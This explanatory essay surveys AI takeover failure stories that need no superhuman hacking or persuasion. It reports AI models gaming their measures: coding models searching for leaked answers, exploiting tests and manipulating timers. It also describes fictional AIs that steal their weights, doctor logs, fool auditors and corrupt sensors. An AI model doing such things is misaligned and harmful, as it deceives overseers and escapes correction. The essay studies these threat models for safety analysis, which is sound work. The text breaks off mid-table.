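# AI disaster stories that do not need superhuman hacking or persuasion

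## What hacking and persuasion do in AI takeover stories

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse, either because the systems seize it or because people give it to them. Concern about takeover usually starts from misalignment. Developers train an AI system on data and feedback instead of writing its behavior line by line, so it may end up pursuing goals they did not intend. But misalignment alone does not explain how an AI system could gain control over humanity. Writers on AI risk tell failure stories, which are narratives of how AI development ends in catastrophe, to show that a causal path exists.

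Few of these authors mean the details as forecasts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano ends one of the best-known examples, *What failure looks like* (2019), by remarking that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, devote three chapters of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a takeover by an AI named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, they stand by only the ending as a prediction.

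An improbable detail does little to weaken a failure story, because the author can replace it with another. The story is weakened more when every version of it needs the same ability and the reader doubts that any AI system will have it. An enabler is an ability that gets the AI past an obstacle in the story. The two enablers that skeptics most often doubt are superhuman hacking, which lets an AI break into any computer, and superhuman persuasion, which lets it win over any person.

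### Bostrom's superpowers

Hacking and persuasion are both on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, summarizes the list in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). An AI with these powers could do its own research on building better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate human psychology, generate vast wealth quickly, plan so well that it never makes a takeover attempt people could detect and stop, and develop cheap weapons that overpower human militaries.

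In *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, an AI uses hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. It uses social manipulation to escape human control too, and also to win support and steer people toward the actions it prefers. The guide describes Bostrom's sample takeover in four stages: researchers build an AI that can help improve itself, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, it prepares in secret, and it acts openly. Hacking and manipulation matter most in the third stage, when the AI already has a plan but still runs on other people's machines.

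Bostrom reserves the word "super" for abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Other writers set a lower bar. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes, speaks of "advanced capabilities" once a system outperforms the best humans at some set of important tasks, and he counts persuasion and manipulation among them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* a system that does every kind of remote work more skillfully than the most capable humans. The lower bar is the useful one for sorting stories. An ability is superhuman if it lies clearly beyond the best human professionals or teams at the same task; being faster, cheaper or more numerous is not enough. The difference matters because an author can truthfully say that a story contains no Bostromian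 superpower even if its AI hacks better than every security team on Earth.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of Bostrom the reading guide quotes, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. The usual answer to Davis is that hacking and persuasion would let an AI use its intelligence to control machines and people without needing a body, a bank account or anyone's consent.

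### The five jobs

An AI with hostile aims starts from a weak position because it is a file of numbers on hardware owned by a company that can switch it off. In a story that begins there, the AI uses hacking and persuasion to do five things: escape confinement, get money and computers, recruit people, avoid detection, and disable the defenses that humans would use once they noticed it. The Sable story includes all five, which can be followed one at a time in SuperSummary's chapter summaries. In the story, a fictional AI company called Galvanic trains Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computing for AI.

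| Job | How Sable does it |
|---|---|
| Escaping confinement | Gets its own eight-terabyte weight file (the numbers that make up the model) out of Galvanic by exploiting corporate spies, hacking a vulnerability or hiding the data in legitimate transfers |
| Getting money and computers | Acquires 2,000 GPUs through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted server capacity; later also earns wages as a fake remote freelancer |
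| Recruiting people | Befriends isolated individuals, runs social media personas through human proxies, bribes researchers, and has an intermediary house robots in a remote barn |
| Avoiding detection | Swaps the weights of Galvanic's next model for its own design and doctors the logs |
| Disabling defenses | Corrupts rival companies' training runs, creates scandals, and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing |

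Several cells of the table list alternatives. The authors explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that they wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. A reader who doesn't believe the bank fraud still has to consider the blackmail. But nearly all the alternatives depend on the same two abilities, so a reader who doubts those abilities can reject most of the table.

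Some of Sable's success also comes more from human incuriosity than from skill. In his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus points out that intelligence agencies in the story detect Sable's cyberattacks but always attribute them to a group of human hackers. He finds that implausible in a world whose AI has reached Sable's level. He also reads the obstacles in the story as places where people could make a takeover harder, for instance with tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or with cheap language models that continuously review what a more powerful system writes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, where they grant that radically better internet security would make it harder for AIs to hide code.

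### The replacement test

One test of whether a story needs superhuman hacking or persuasion is whether the disaster would still follow if competent human professionals did all of the AI's hacking and persuading. These professionals could include penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their systems), fraudsters, lobbyists and recruiters. Everything else in the story stays the same, including the AI's goals and any access people have already granted it.

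A story can include hacking and persuasion and still pass the test. In Karnofsky's story, the AIs look for security holes in company servers. He says such holes are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. If he is right, this step does not require superhuman hacking.

Humans could also carry out many of Sable's early steps individually, since criminals already steal cryptocurrency and spies already steal files. The difficulty is succeeding at every step in a row. If a plan has ten independent obstacles and a competent team has a 90 percent chance of getting past each one, the team gets past all ten only about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If the chance at each obstacle rises to 99 percent, the whole plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Superhuman ability makes that kind of difference in a takeover story. It lets the AI complete an unbroken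 run of break-ins across companies and countries without being traced, which is beyond human reach even if humans could manage each break-in separately.

The same arithmetic shows why having many options matters. Two independent routes past an obstacle, each with a 90% chance of working, also give a 99% chance of getting past it. Real routes are not independent, because a failed attempt puts defenders on guard. The other jobs therefore depend most on avoiding detection, which is also the job where ordinary professionals would be the worst substitutes for Sable.

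A story can technically pass the test by replacing superhuman hacking with another superhuman ability. Some military AI laboratories in the book keep their networks physically cut off from the outside, so Sable cannot reach them. Instead, a specialized version of Sable designs a virus that gives people a dozen kinds of cancer, and the crisis leaves humanity dependent on AI for treatment. According to the book, even the long middle of the story is optional, because an AI that simply improved itself to superintelligence could have gone straight to the final chapter. But a reader who doubted the superhuman hacker has little reason to prefer a story with a superhuman virologist. The stories worth comparing with Sable's are those that replace the hacking with something other than a new superpower.

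The hardest case to classify is AIs with ordinary skill that work fast and in large numbers. Karnofsky imagines AIs that are no better than capable people at any one task, and estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Whether the whole population is superhuman depends on the task. Searching software for flaws is easy to split among copies, so a million ordinary searchers will find holes that no existing team has had time to look for. Numbers help much less in persuading one particular, wary general, because the thousandth mediocre pitch is no better than the first and more likely to arouse suspicion. They do help when any convert will do, since a large population of AIs can approach millions of people and keep the few who say yes.

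Some writers treat this multiplication as a change in kind. One is the security technologist Bruce Schneier, whose *The Coming AI Hackers* describes AI systems that find and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems at unprecedented speed, scale and scope. Bostrom devotes a chapter to the different ways an intelligence can be super, including speed and numbers. It is clearer to separate skill from quantity by running the test twice. The strict version replaces the AI with one competent team for each task. The loose version allows as many ordinary professionals as the story has AIs, all working at the AIs' pace. Karnofsky's comparison is a loose test of this kind. He asks how worried we should be about a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet, and he answers that we should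 be worried. A story that fails the strict test and passes the loose one does not need superhuman hacking or persuasion, but its author must explain where all the copies come from and why they act together.

### Power that AIs seize and power that people give them

An AI needs hacking or persuasion for these five jobs mainly when someone is trying to contain it, or would try if they knew what it was doing. Delegation, in which people give AI systems decisions, resources or authority because they benefit from doing so, can accomplish all five legally. A company that sells access to its model has already given it contact with the outside world. A firm that puts an AI in charge of purchasing has given it a budget, and employees who already take their assignments from a scheduling system don't need to be recruited. An AI doesn't need to hide work it is authorized to do. Managers may remove a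 safeguard themselves if it slows the business down.

Delegating power to an AI is not a takeover as long as people can take the power back. A firm that can still dismiss its AI purchasing agent, for example, has not lost control of its purchasing. A story in which people hand power to AI therefore needs a reason why they don't take it back while they still can.

In many stories, including Sable's, the AI takes some of its power and is given the rest. Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, whose networks then host it. After the plague breaks out, humanity devotes every GPU in the world to running a smaller version of Sable because it can design individual cures, and labor shortages end all resistance to automation. People openly hand over the computers in response to an emergency that Sable secretly engineered. It therefore makes more sense to classify each step as taking or receiving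 than to classify the whole story.

In three of the stories that avoid, or try to avoid, superhuman hacking and persuasion, humans mostly give control away. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a society whose institutions pursue measurable proxies for what people actually want, until human intentions no longer steer it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch describes companies that automate themselves under competitive pressure, which is the loss that firms or states expect if they hold back from AI while their rivals do not. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human influence could erode as the economy, the state and culture stop depending on human participation.

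In three other stories, people first give AIs power, and the AIs later seize control. In the second part of Christiano's 2019 essay, AI systems gain influence by being useful and stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from their failure. In his *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people patch one AI failure after another until the systems take control of the sensors people use to watch them. Karnofsky's AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, then turn on humanity when they see a chance to win together. The most recent contribution, Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues for the whole class of scenarios named in its title.

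## Handing decisions to systems that pursue what can be measured

Part I of *What failure looks like* starts from the point that trial and error works only when someone can tell fairly soon whether an attempt succeeded. In Christiano's example, a campaigner who wants a voter named Bob to choose Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behavior and search the model for whatever would win his vote. Trial and error does not work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can count how often such help succeeds. Success depends on whether electing Alice would actually lead to the society Bob wants, so the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well.

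Reported crimes are similarly easier to count than crimes prevented, and wealth on paper is easier to count than control over real resources. Institutions already favor what is easier to count. Christiano argues that machine learning will make this imbalance worse, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies against a score and helps much less where there is no score. Human discussion about what future to aim for doesn't improve at the same rate, so it gradually loses influence over what happens.

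People try to harness the new methods by giving them measurable proxies to pursue. Christiano follows four groups whose proxies come apart from their purposes:

- Companies use profit as the measure of the value they deliver to consumers. Eventually the most profitable strategies are mostly manipulation of consumers, capture of regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors in those companies grow richer and try to use the money to affect the world, but advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.
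- Police forces bring down complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. In the end they do it by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and later keep up that appearance by undermining people's ability to perceive the problems at all.

All four endings involve manipulation, which the systems pick up by trial and error because it raises the score.

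For a while, people can repair the damage by improving proxies that have gone wrong and banning the worst abuses. This works as long as someone understands the system well enough to see which changes would help. Once the system is too complex for that, people have to find repairs by trial and error, which requires another measure to score the results. For instance, a regulator might have an AI try thousands of anti-fraud rules and keep those that reduce the amount of fraud detected, which also favors rules that make fraud harder to detect. In the last stage, millions of systems that each pursue some simple goal together resist large attempts at reform.

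There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and educated observers can disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems' purposes are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The appearance of prosperity is also one of the easily measured goals that the systems pursue.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better result

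Choosing by an imperfect measure does not by itself produce this outcome. Suppose a firm compares 10 plans. Each has a true value V and a measurement error E, and the firm sees only the sum, M = V + E. If V and E are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1), M has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages about 1.54, so the plan with the highest M has an expected M of 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. V and E contribute equally to the variation in M, so on average half of any score is real value.

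| Plans compared | Expected M of the chosen plan | Expected V | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

With 1,000 plans, the top score overstates the chosen plan's value by more, so the firm will be more disappointed by the results, but the plan is also about twice as good. As long as the error is independent of the value, picking the top score never does worse on average than picking at random, however many plans the firm compares.

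Part I therefore also needs measures that a system can raise at the expense of value. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a small example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in 2026). A world has two good features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and the true value of the world is x + y. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The best attainable world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so people maximize happiness alone.

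Suppose they begin with 3 of each, for a total of 6. At first they can raise happiness without reducing beauty, because some resources are idle, and the total rises to about 6.58. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty. When happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and the total is back to 6. Raising happiness by a final 0.25 uses up the remaining beauty and leaves a total of 4.25. Anyone who watched only the happiness figure would have seen steady improvement.

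The same process can also leave the world slightly better off. If both features start at 2, for a total of 4, maximizing happiness still leads to a total of 4.25. Neth builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every feature uses up resources and maximizing the proxy eventually pushes all the features it leaves out to their lowest possible level. Whether that is worse than the present depends on how much of the unmeasured good the world already has. Neth thinks the present world usually has enough of it that maximizing the proxy would make things worse. His result concerns the long run, though, and does not show how soon the decline begins.

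*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* looks at such cases across biology and society and calls the pattern "proxy failure", by analogy with market failure. The term covers any divergence between the proxy and the goal, including mild ones. Christiano's scenario requires a severe divergence that people cannot reverse.

### The factory and its auditors

The errors in the V + E calculation arose by chance, but in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* AI systems create them. "Outer" refers to a mismatch between the objective that developers train a system on and what people want. Christiano supposes that the systems faithfully pursue their training objective, which is to make things look good to human judges with the best available instruments.

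The story opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, invest money on the basis of AI-generated audits, and design drones and new AI systems. At first this makes sense to the people involved. But soon nobody can explain why one factory design is better than another, so developers can no longer train a system on whether its designs look right to an expert. Instead, people judge by whether the company pays its shareholders, its products sell and cities stay safe in war games.

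Three early failures get past these checks. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, producing an excellent fourth-quarter report with no revenue behind it. In the terms of the calculation, the factory has found it easier to produce E than V. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the communications coming out of it, so that everything there still looks fine.

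People fix all three problems. They attach a large penalty to fraud that comes to light later, so the adviser has a reason to avoid anything investigators will eventually uncover. They replace the original figures in training with corrected audits, and they use satellites to check what the city's own communications report. Then they add more oversight. They audit the auditors, record the auditors' offices and email in case someone threatens them, and back up each camera with a hundred others in case someone corrupts its link. The systems learn to treat early indicators only as clues to the real goal, which includes making sure that nothing looks suspicious next year.

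The later repairs also work, but people no longer understand them. Drones become capable of theft, kidnapping and extortion that nobody can trace to an owner, and new regulations then make such attacks easier to attribute. Humans see only more cameras, complicated bookkeeping and safe cities, while AI systems build and maintain the rest of the solution. To find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons, people have to ask another AI. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way a human would understand.

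By this point, oversight prevents any catastrophe that cameras would record, because the systems would forecast it and avoid it. The remaining danger is a catastrophe that does not appear in the reports. Eventually the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, replace the training data with data that always shows good results, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Part of this is hacking, but machines had already built the sensors and most of the communications network.

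Christiano doesn't present this as the most likely future. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts. He suspects that real societies would be less unified, with AI systems committing widespread fraud and theft until the mechanisms for correcting them broke down. He also centers the story on a transition of about three years. A much slower transition would make it significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems.

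### Exploited measures in real training

Something like the factory's trick happens on a small scale when developers train AI systems to program. In a common form of reinforcement learning (RL), a model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a bug, and it earns a reward if its repair passes a hidden set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for fixing the bug. When a model earns the reward without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking. Developers take many of these tasks from the history of real projects, where someone has already fixed the bug. If any of that later work remains in the model's copy, the model can easily hack the reward by looking up the answer.

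*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training one model on a mixture of tasks, describes an early training run in which the model exploited leaked solutions to a set of coding tasks called CodeWorld. It did so in 12.33 percent of all attempts and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a positive reward. The second figure matters more because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned the reward, which in those attempts included finding the answer and copying it.

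*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether coding models would look for the answer to a task even when it wasn't there. Gui gave nine models the same tools and 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, and ran each model three times on every task. The models could read the code but not change it, and Gui had removed the projects' later history and blocked internet access. Nearly all the models searched for the answer anyway. Gui did not count routine browsing of the history, or cases in which a model remembered the fix from its training. The models typically began with an honest attempt. When it stalled, they searched the project's history, then its low-level storage, and finally the rest of the machine's files.

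The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, and Gui had chosen hard tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often models do this in everyday work. They also measure attempts rather than successes, because there was no answer to find. Gui thinks the models learned a shortcut in earlier training environments that leaked answers, and that the behavior is not a sign of intelligence. If so, it fits Christiano's first step well, because it requires only ordinary skill and a carelessly designed reward.

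It is harder to establish whether RL itself is responsible, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) addresses this by comparing sibling models that differ in their RL training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, on a tool-use benchmark of this kind, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the measure in 0.6 percent of cases and its RL-tuned sibling R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. The survey calls this evidence suggestive, and the comparison covers only one family of models, but the result is consistent with Christiano's claim that optimizing harder against a score produces more exploitation of it.

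Outside evaluators have seen similar behavior in tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites 2025 reports by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, about OpenAI's o3 and, in a preliminary evaluation, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *EvalSafetyGap* describes METR cases in which models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance.

These numbers should not be added together. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting the tests, tampering with the environment in which the tests run, and neglecting aspects of quality that nobody measures. The last is closest to Neth's example and to Part I, while the figures from *Maco-RL* and Gui concern copied answers. A copied repair may be perfectly good, and the damage lies in what the model learns from it. The coding evidence therefore strongly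 supports the claim that AI systems find flaws in their measures, but gives much weaker support to the claim that these flaws go on to ruin what people care about.

### Replacing a measure that has failed

People also notice bad measures and replace them. *Maco-RL* reports that its developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering. On another set of tasks, an AI grader was too lenient toward invalid uses of software tools, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The developers tightened the checks, and training then stayed stable.

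*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an online response to Christiano's essay, makes this objection with an older case. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems with many constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. Using a powerful new method had let him see the flaws in his objective before he ate anything.

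Neth considers a general version of Dantzig's approach, in which people pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, build a better proxy and begin again. They can do this without measuring everything they value, but they need to know whether life is getting better or worse overall. If an AI is doing the optimizing, it also has to let them switch it off.

Christiano answers that this overall judgment will eventually fail. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI research podcast AXRP, he compares an AI system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fakes a week's results and the manager finds out a week later, the manager can fix the problem by basing reviews on how the work looks after a month. Every observed failure can be fixed in a similar way, by judging the work over a longer period or checking it more thoroughly. The failures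 that remain are always slower or more elaborate than any seen before. The record of successful fixes looks reassuring, even though none of them changed the employee's motive.

Christiano gives a second reason for doubt in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Suppose an AI system disables a server to hide an error, and its developers give it a low score for doing so. The system may learn not to do such things, or it may learn to make sure no human finds out. Either lesson would remove the visible failures, and Christiano says it is unclear which one training would produce. He also says that if the problem is real, clear experimental evidence will probably appear in advance.

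Developers already use AI for some of their repairs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two fixes that any engineer can understand: the developers of a coding model removed later history from the projects and tested each submission in a separate environment. They also had another AI model examine the submissions that passed the tests, and gave no reward to those it classified as hacks. The AI judge's verdict thus becomes part of the measure, and a hack that the judge misses gets the same reward as an honest solution. This is an early and limited case of the automated repair that Christiano predicts. The important difference from his story is that engineers can still read the code and check the judge's verdicts themselves.

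The strength of his answer therefore depends on whether people lose that ability across most of the economy before they find measures, or training methods, that don't need constant repair. Even then, people could stop using a system without understanding it, but in the interview with Filan, Christiano gives two reasons why they might not. Stopping would mean giving up a great deal of value to avoid a danger that nobody could identify precisely. Each developer could also reply that "if we don't do this thing, someone else will do it even worse".

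## Competition that removes people from the economy and the state

A company may keep using a system that worries it because it expects its rivals to go ahead anyway. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) attributes the whole disaster to this pressure. "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many actors, with none in charge. His main story is about a group of automated companies that he calls the production web.

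### The production web

The story starts when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies turn it into "management assistants", which read a client's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. It continues in six steps:

1. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and can even settle conflicts. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.
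2. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they trade more and more with one another. Suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and robotic manufacturers form a web that can run without input from any company outside it.
3. One of these companies develops a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most companies in the web. The workers receive generous retirement packages.
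4. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that could have told them what the companies are doing.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Courts offer little help, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of goods at very low prices.
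6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

Until the last step, nobody has to break into a computer or win over a reluctant board. People buy the software because it makes them money, and it does work that managers and engineers already do. The last step requires the machines to have some control of armed force, since they must be able to keep people out of a factory.

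Critch then changes the details, but every variant ends in human extinction. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, some banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But a few countries relax their rules to attract the web, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. By that point, a government could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

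The variants share what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process". His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead or follow. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, illustrates it with markets, where the roles of producer and consumer, and the presence or absence of monopolies and unions, can explain an outcome better than the choices of any particular firm. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which eliminates slow producers, in this case humans.

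If Critch is right, a regulator who shuts down one company or corrects its software achieves little, because another company takes over its role. Similarly, it may even be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. Critch recommends finding ways to reduce the competitive pressure on everyone, as well as working to make individual systems safe.

Critch's variants don't show that the process is as robust as he suggests. He changes who automates what, and in which order, but always assumes that governments and banks eventually fall behind. A story in which regulators used equally fast software and had the legal power to act on its findings would be a harder test of that assumption.

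Critch also tells a version that takes about two years. A company releases free bargaining software, and people use it to build autonomous organizations that broker deals for profit. By day 90, many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably and can infer private information. Some publish news sites that leak true facts about companies to make those companies more willing to deal. Later, armed drones visit national leaders to encourage them to accept a disarmament agreement. A reader who doubts that AI could have superhuman powers of persuasion has good reason to doubt this version too. The slower versions rely less on such abilities because people have years to hand over control themselves.

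### How large the competitive advantage has to be

In Critch's first step, companies that don't automate fall behind. How fast this happens determines whether anyone has time to react. Suppose a firm that hands all its decisions to AI starts with 1 percent of a market. Its revenue grows by 15 percent a year, while the rest of the market grows by 10 percent.

The firm starts with 1% of the market, so the ratio of its revenue to everyone else's is 1/99. Its revenue grows 15% a year and everyone else's grows 10%, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.15/1.10, or about 1.045, each year. The firm has half the market when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.15/1.10) years, or about 103.

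| Yearly growth of the delegating firm | Yearly growth of the rest | Share after 10 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 1.6% | 103 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.4% | 53 |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 15 |
| 100% | 10% | 80% | 8 |

With the smallest advantage in the table, hardly anyone would notice the firm after a decade, and governments would have generations to respond. At 50 percent growth, the firm takes half the market in about 15 years, but only if it sustains that growth throughout, which multiplies its revenue more than 400 times. The story is therefore urgent only if delegation brings a large and lasting advantage or spreads for some other reason.

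Full delegation to AI can spread through imitation. Suppose firms that delegate fully grow 15 percent a year while others grow 10 percent, and 5 percent of the remaining business switches to full delegation each year. Delegating firms then reach half the market in about 11 years. Almost all of that speed comes from copying, since the switch would take about 13 years even if delegation brought no extra growth. Managers who overestimate the advantage could therefore cause the same change as a real advantage would. They could also stop delegating if the results disappointed them and they still had people who knew how to do the work.

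Even if these firms hold half the market, they may not have taken anything from their owners. So Critch's story needs a further reason why the wealth stops reaching people.

### What institutions need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The systems also need human labor and thought to function, which gives them an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. The paper suggests that this second influence may be more important, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

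They cite two figures that show how much the economy needs people. Payments for labor have stayed at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 percent. The figures overlap and can't be added, because the first measures where income goes and the second measures what the country spends it on. Together they describe an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people. Someone who buys a coffee benefits from the work of farmers, drivers and baristas who are mainly looking after themselves, and can pay for it because somebody else needs the buyer's work.

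Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left more complex work to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, displaced workers may have no other work to move to. Employers would have reason to switch, because training a human expert takes years, while copying a trained AI system takes only computing power. Employers of people must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, and few such requirements apply to AI systems. Students and employers also invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over, which adds to the displacement.

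Workers could at first grow richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60. If AI makes the economy five times as large and labor's share falls to 15 percent, workers receive 75. They are a quarter richer, although they have lost most of their share. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment. If labor's share falls to 5 percent instead, workers receive only 25. In the extreme case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. In their simplified model of the transition, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaved like that, rising wages would be weak evidence that workers would remain well off.

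Wages are not people's only source of income, however. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems don't earn wages, all the income goes to the owners. Competition doesn't force owners to give up their property, because a person can let an AI invest without supervision and still own what it earns. Even if AIs did earn substantial wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and distribute the money. Davidson accepts that wealth would become highly concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital, but he denies that all of humanity would lose its economic power.

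Kulveit answered that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and that money can be collected in someone's name without that person having much say over it. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Davidson's argument shows how people could stay rich after their labor has lost its value, but the replies show that they would then depend much more on the state's continued protection.

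### Why the state and culture might stop protecting people

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to this need, since a state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has to offer them something in return. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order. AI could remove each of these needs. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, administer the country with software and use automated surveillance to stop protests before they grow.

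The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which get much of their revenue from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens have less reason to become involved in politics. These effects are only tendencies. Norway stayed democratic through its oil boom, helped by the democratic institutions it already had. Countries that become rich from AI would also differ in the institutions they start with.

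A state could stop responding to its citizens without any change to its constitution. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Elections continue, but voters and even ministers have little effect on what the state does. This could happen without an unusually persuasive AI, as long as the politicians get better advice from the software than from their staff and lose the ability to judge it for themselves.

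Culture has also depended on people, because ideas, habits and beliefs needed human minds to carry them. Some harmful ones spread anyway, but an ideology that ruined its community usually disappeared along with it. Once AI systems can produce, select and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could survive without healthy people to carry it. AI could also speed up the search for material that exploits people's weaknesses, leaving them less time to learn to resist it.

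Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered an emotionally volatile character that called itself Sydney. They posted their conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, could then slip into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight and people did most of the spreading, but the case shows that a pattern of behavior can pass from one AI system to others without anyone planning it.

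Davidson doubted that people would lose control of culture while they still had most of the money, because they would decide what to buy. He expected that people made miserable by AI products would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were doing well. Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He pointed out that people with almost no money can influence the very rich through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson answered that humans would also own the AI systems that produce culture. But a company that owns such systems may use them to get as many clicks as possible, in which case human ownership offers the audience little protection.

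The most extreme version of the cultural argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* includes AI systems that reliably override human judgment, which comes close to superhuman persuasion. The weaker version needs only cheap, personalized material in huge quantities, and it supports the weaker conclusion that people would still have a lively culture of their own but less influence over where society goes.

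### When one institution tries to correct another

Normally, when one of these systems fails, another helps correct it. Voters can demand redistribution when wages fall, and governments can regulate harmful media. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such corrections may move the problem elsewhere.

| Correction | What it depends on | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
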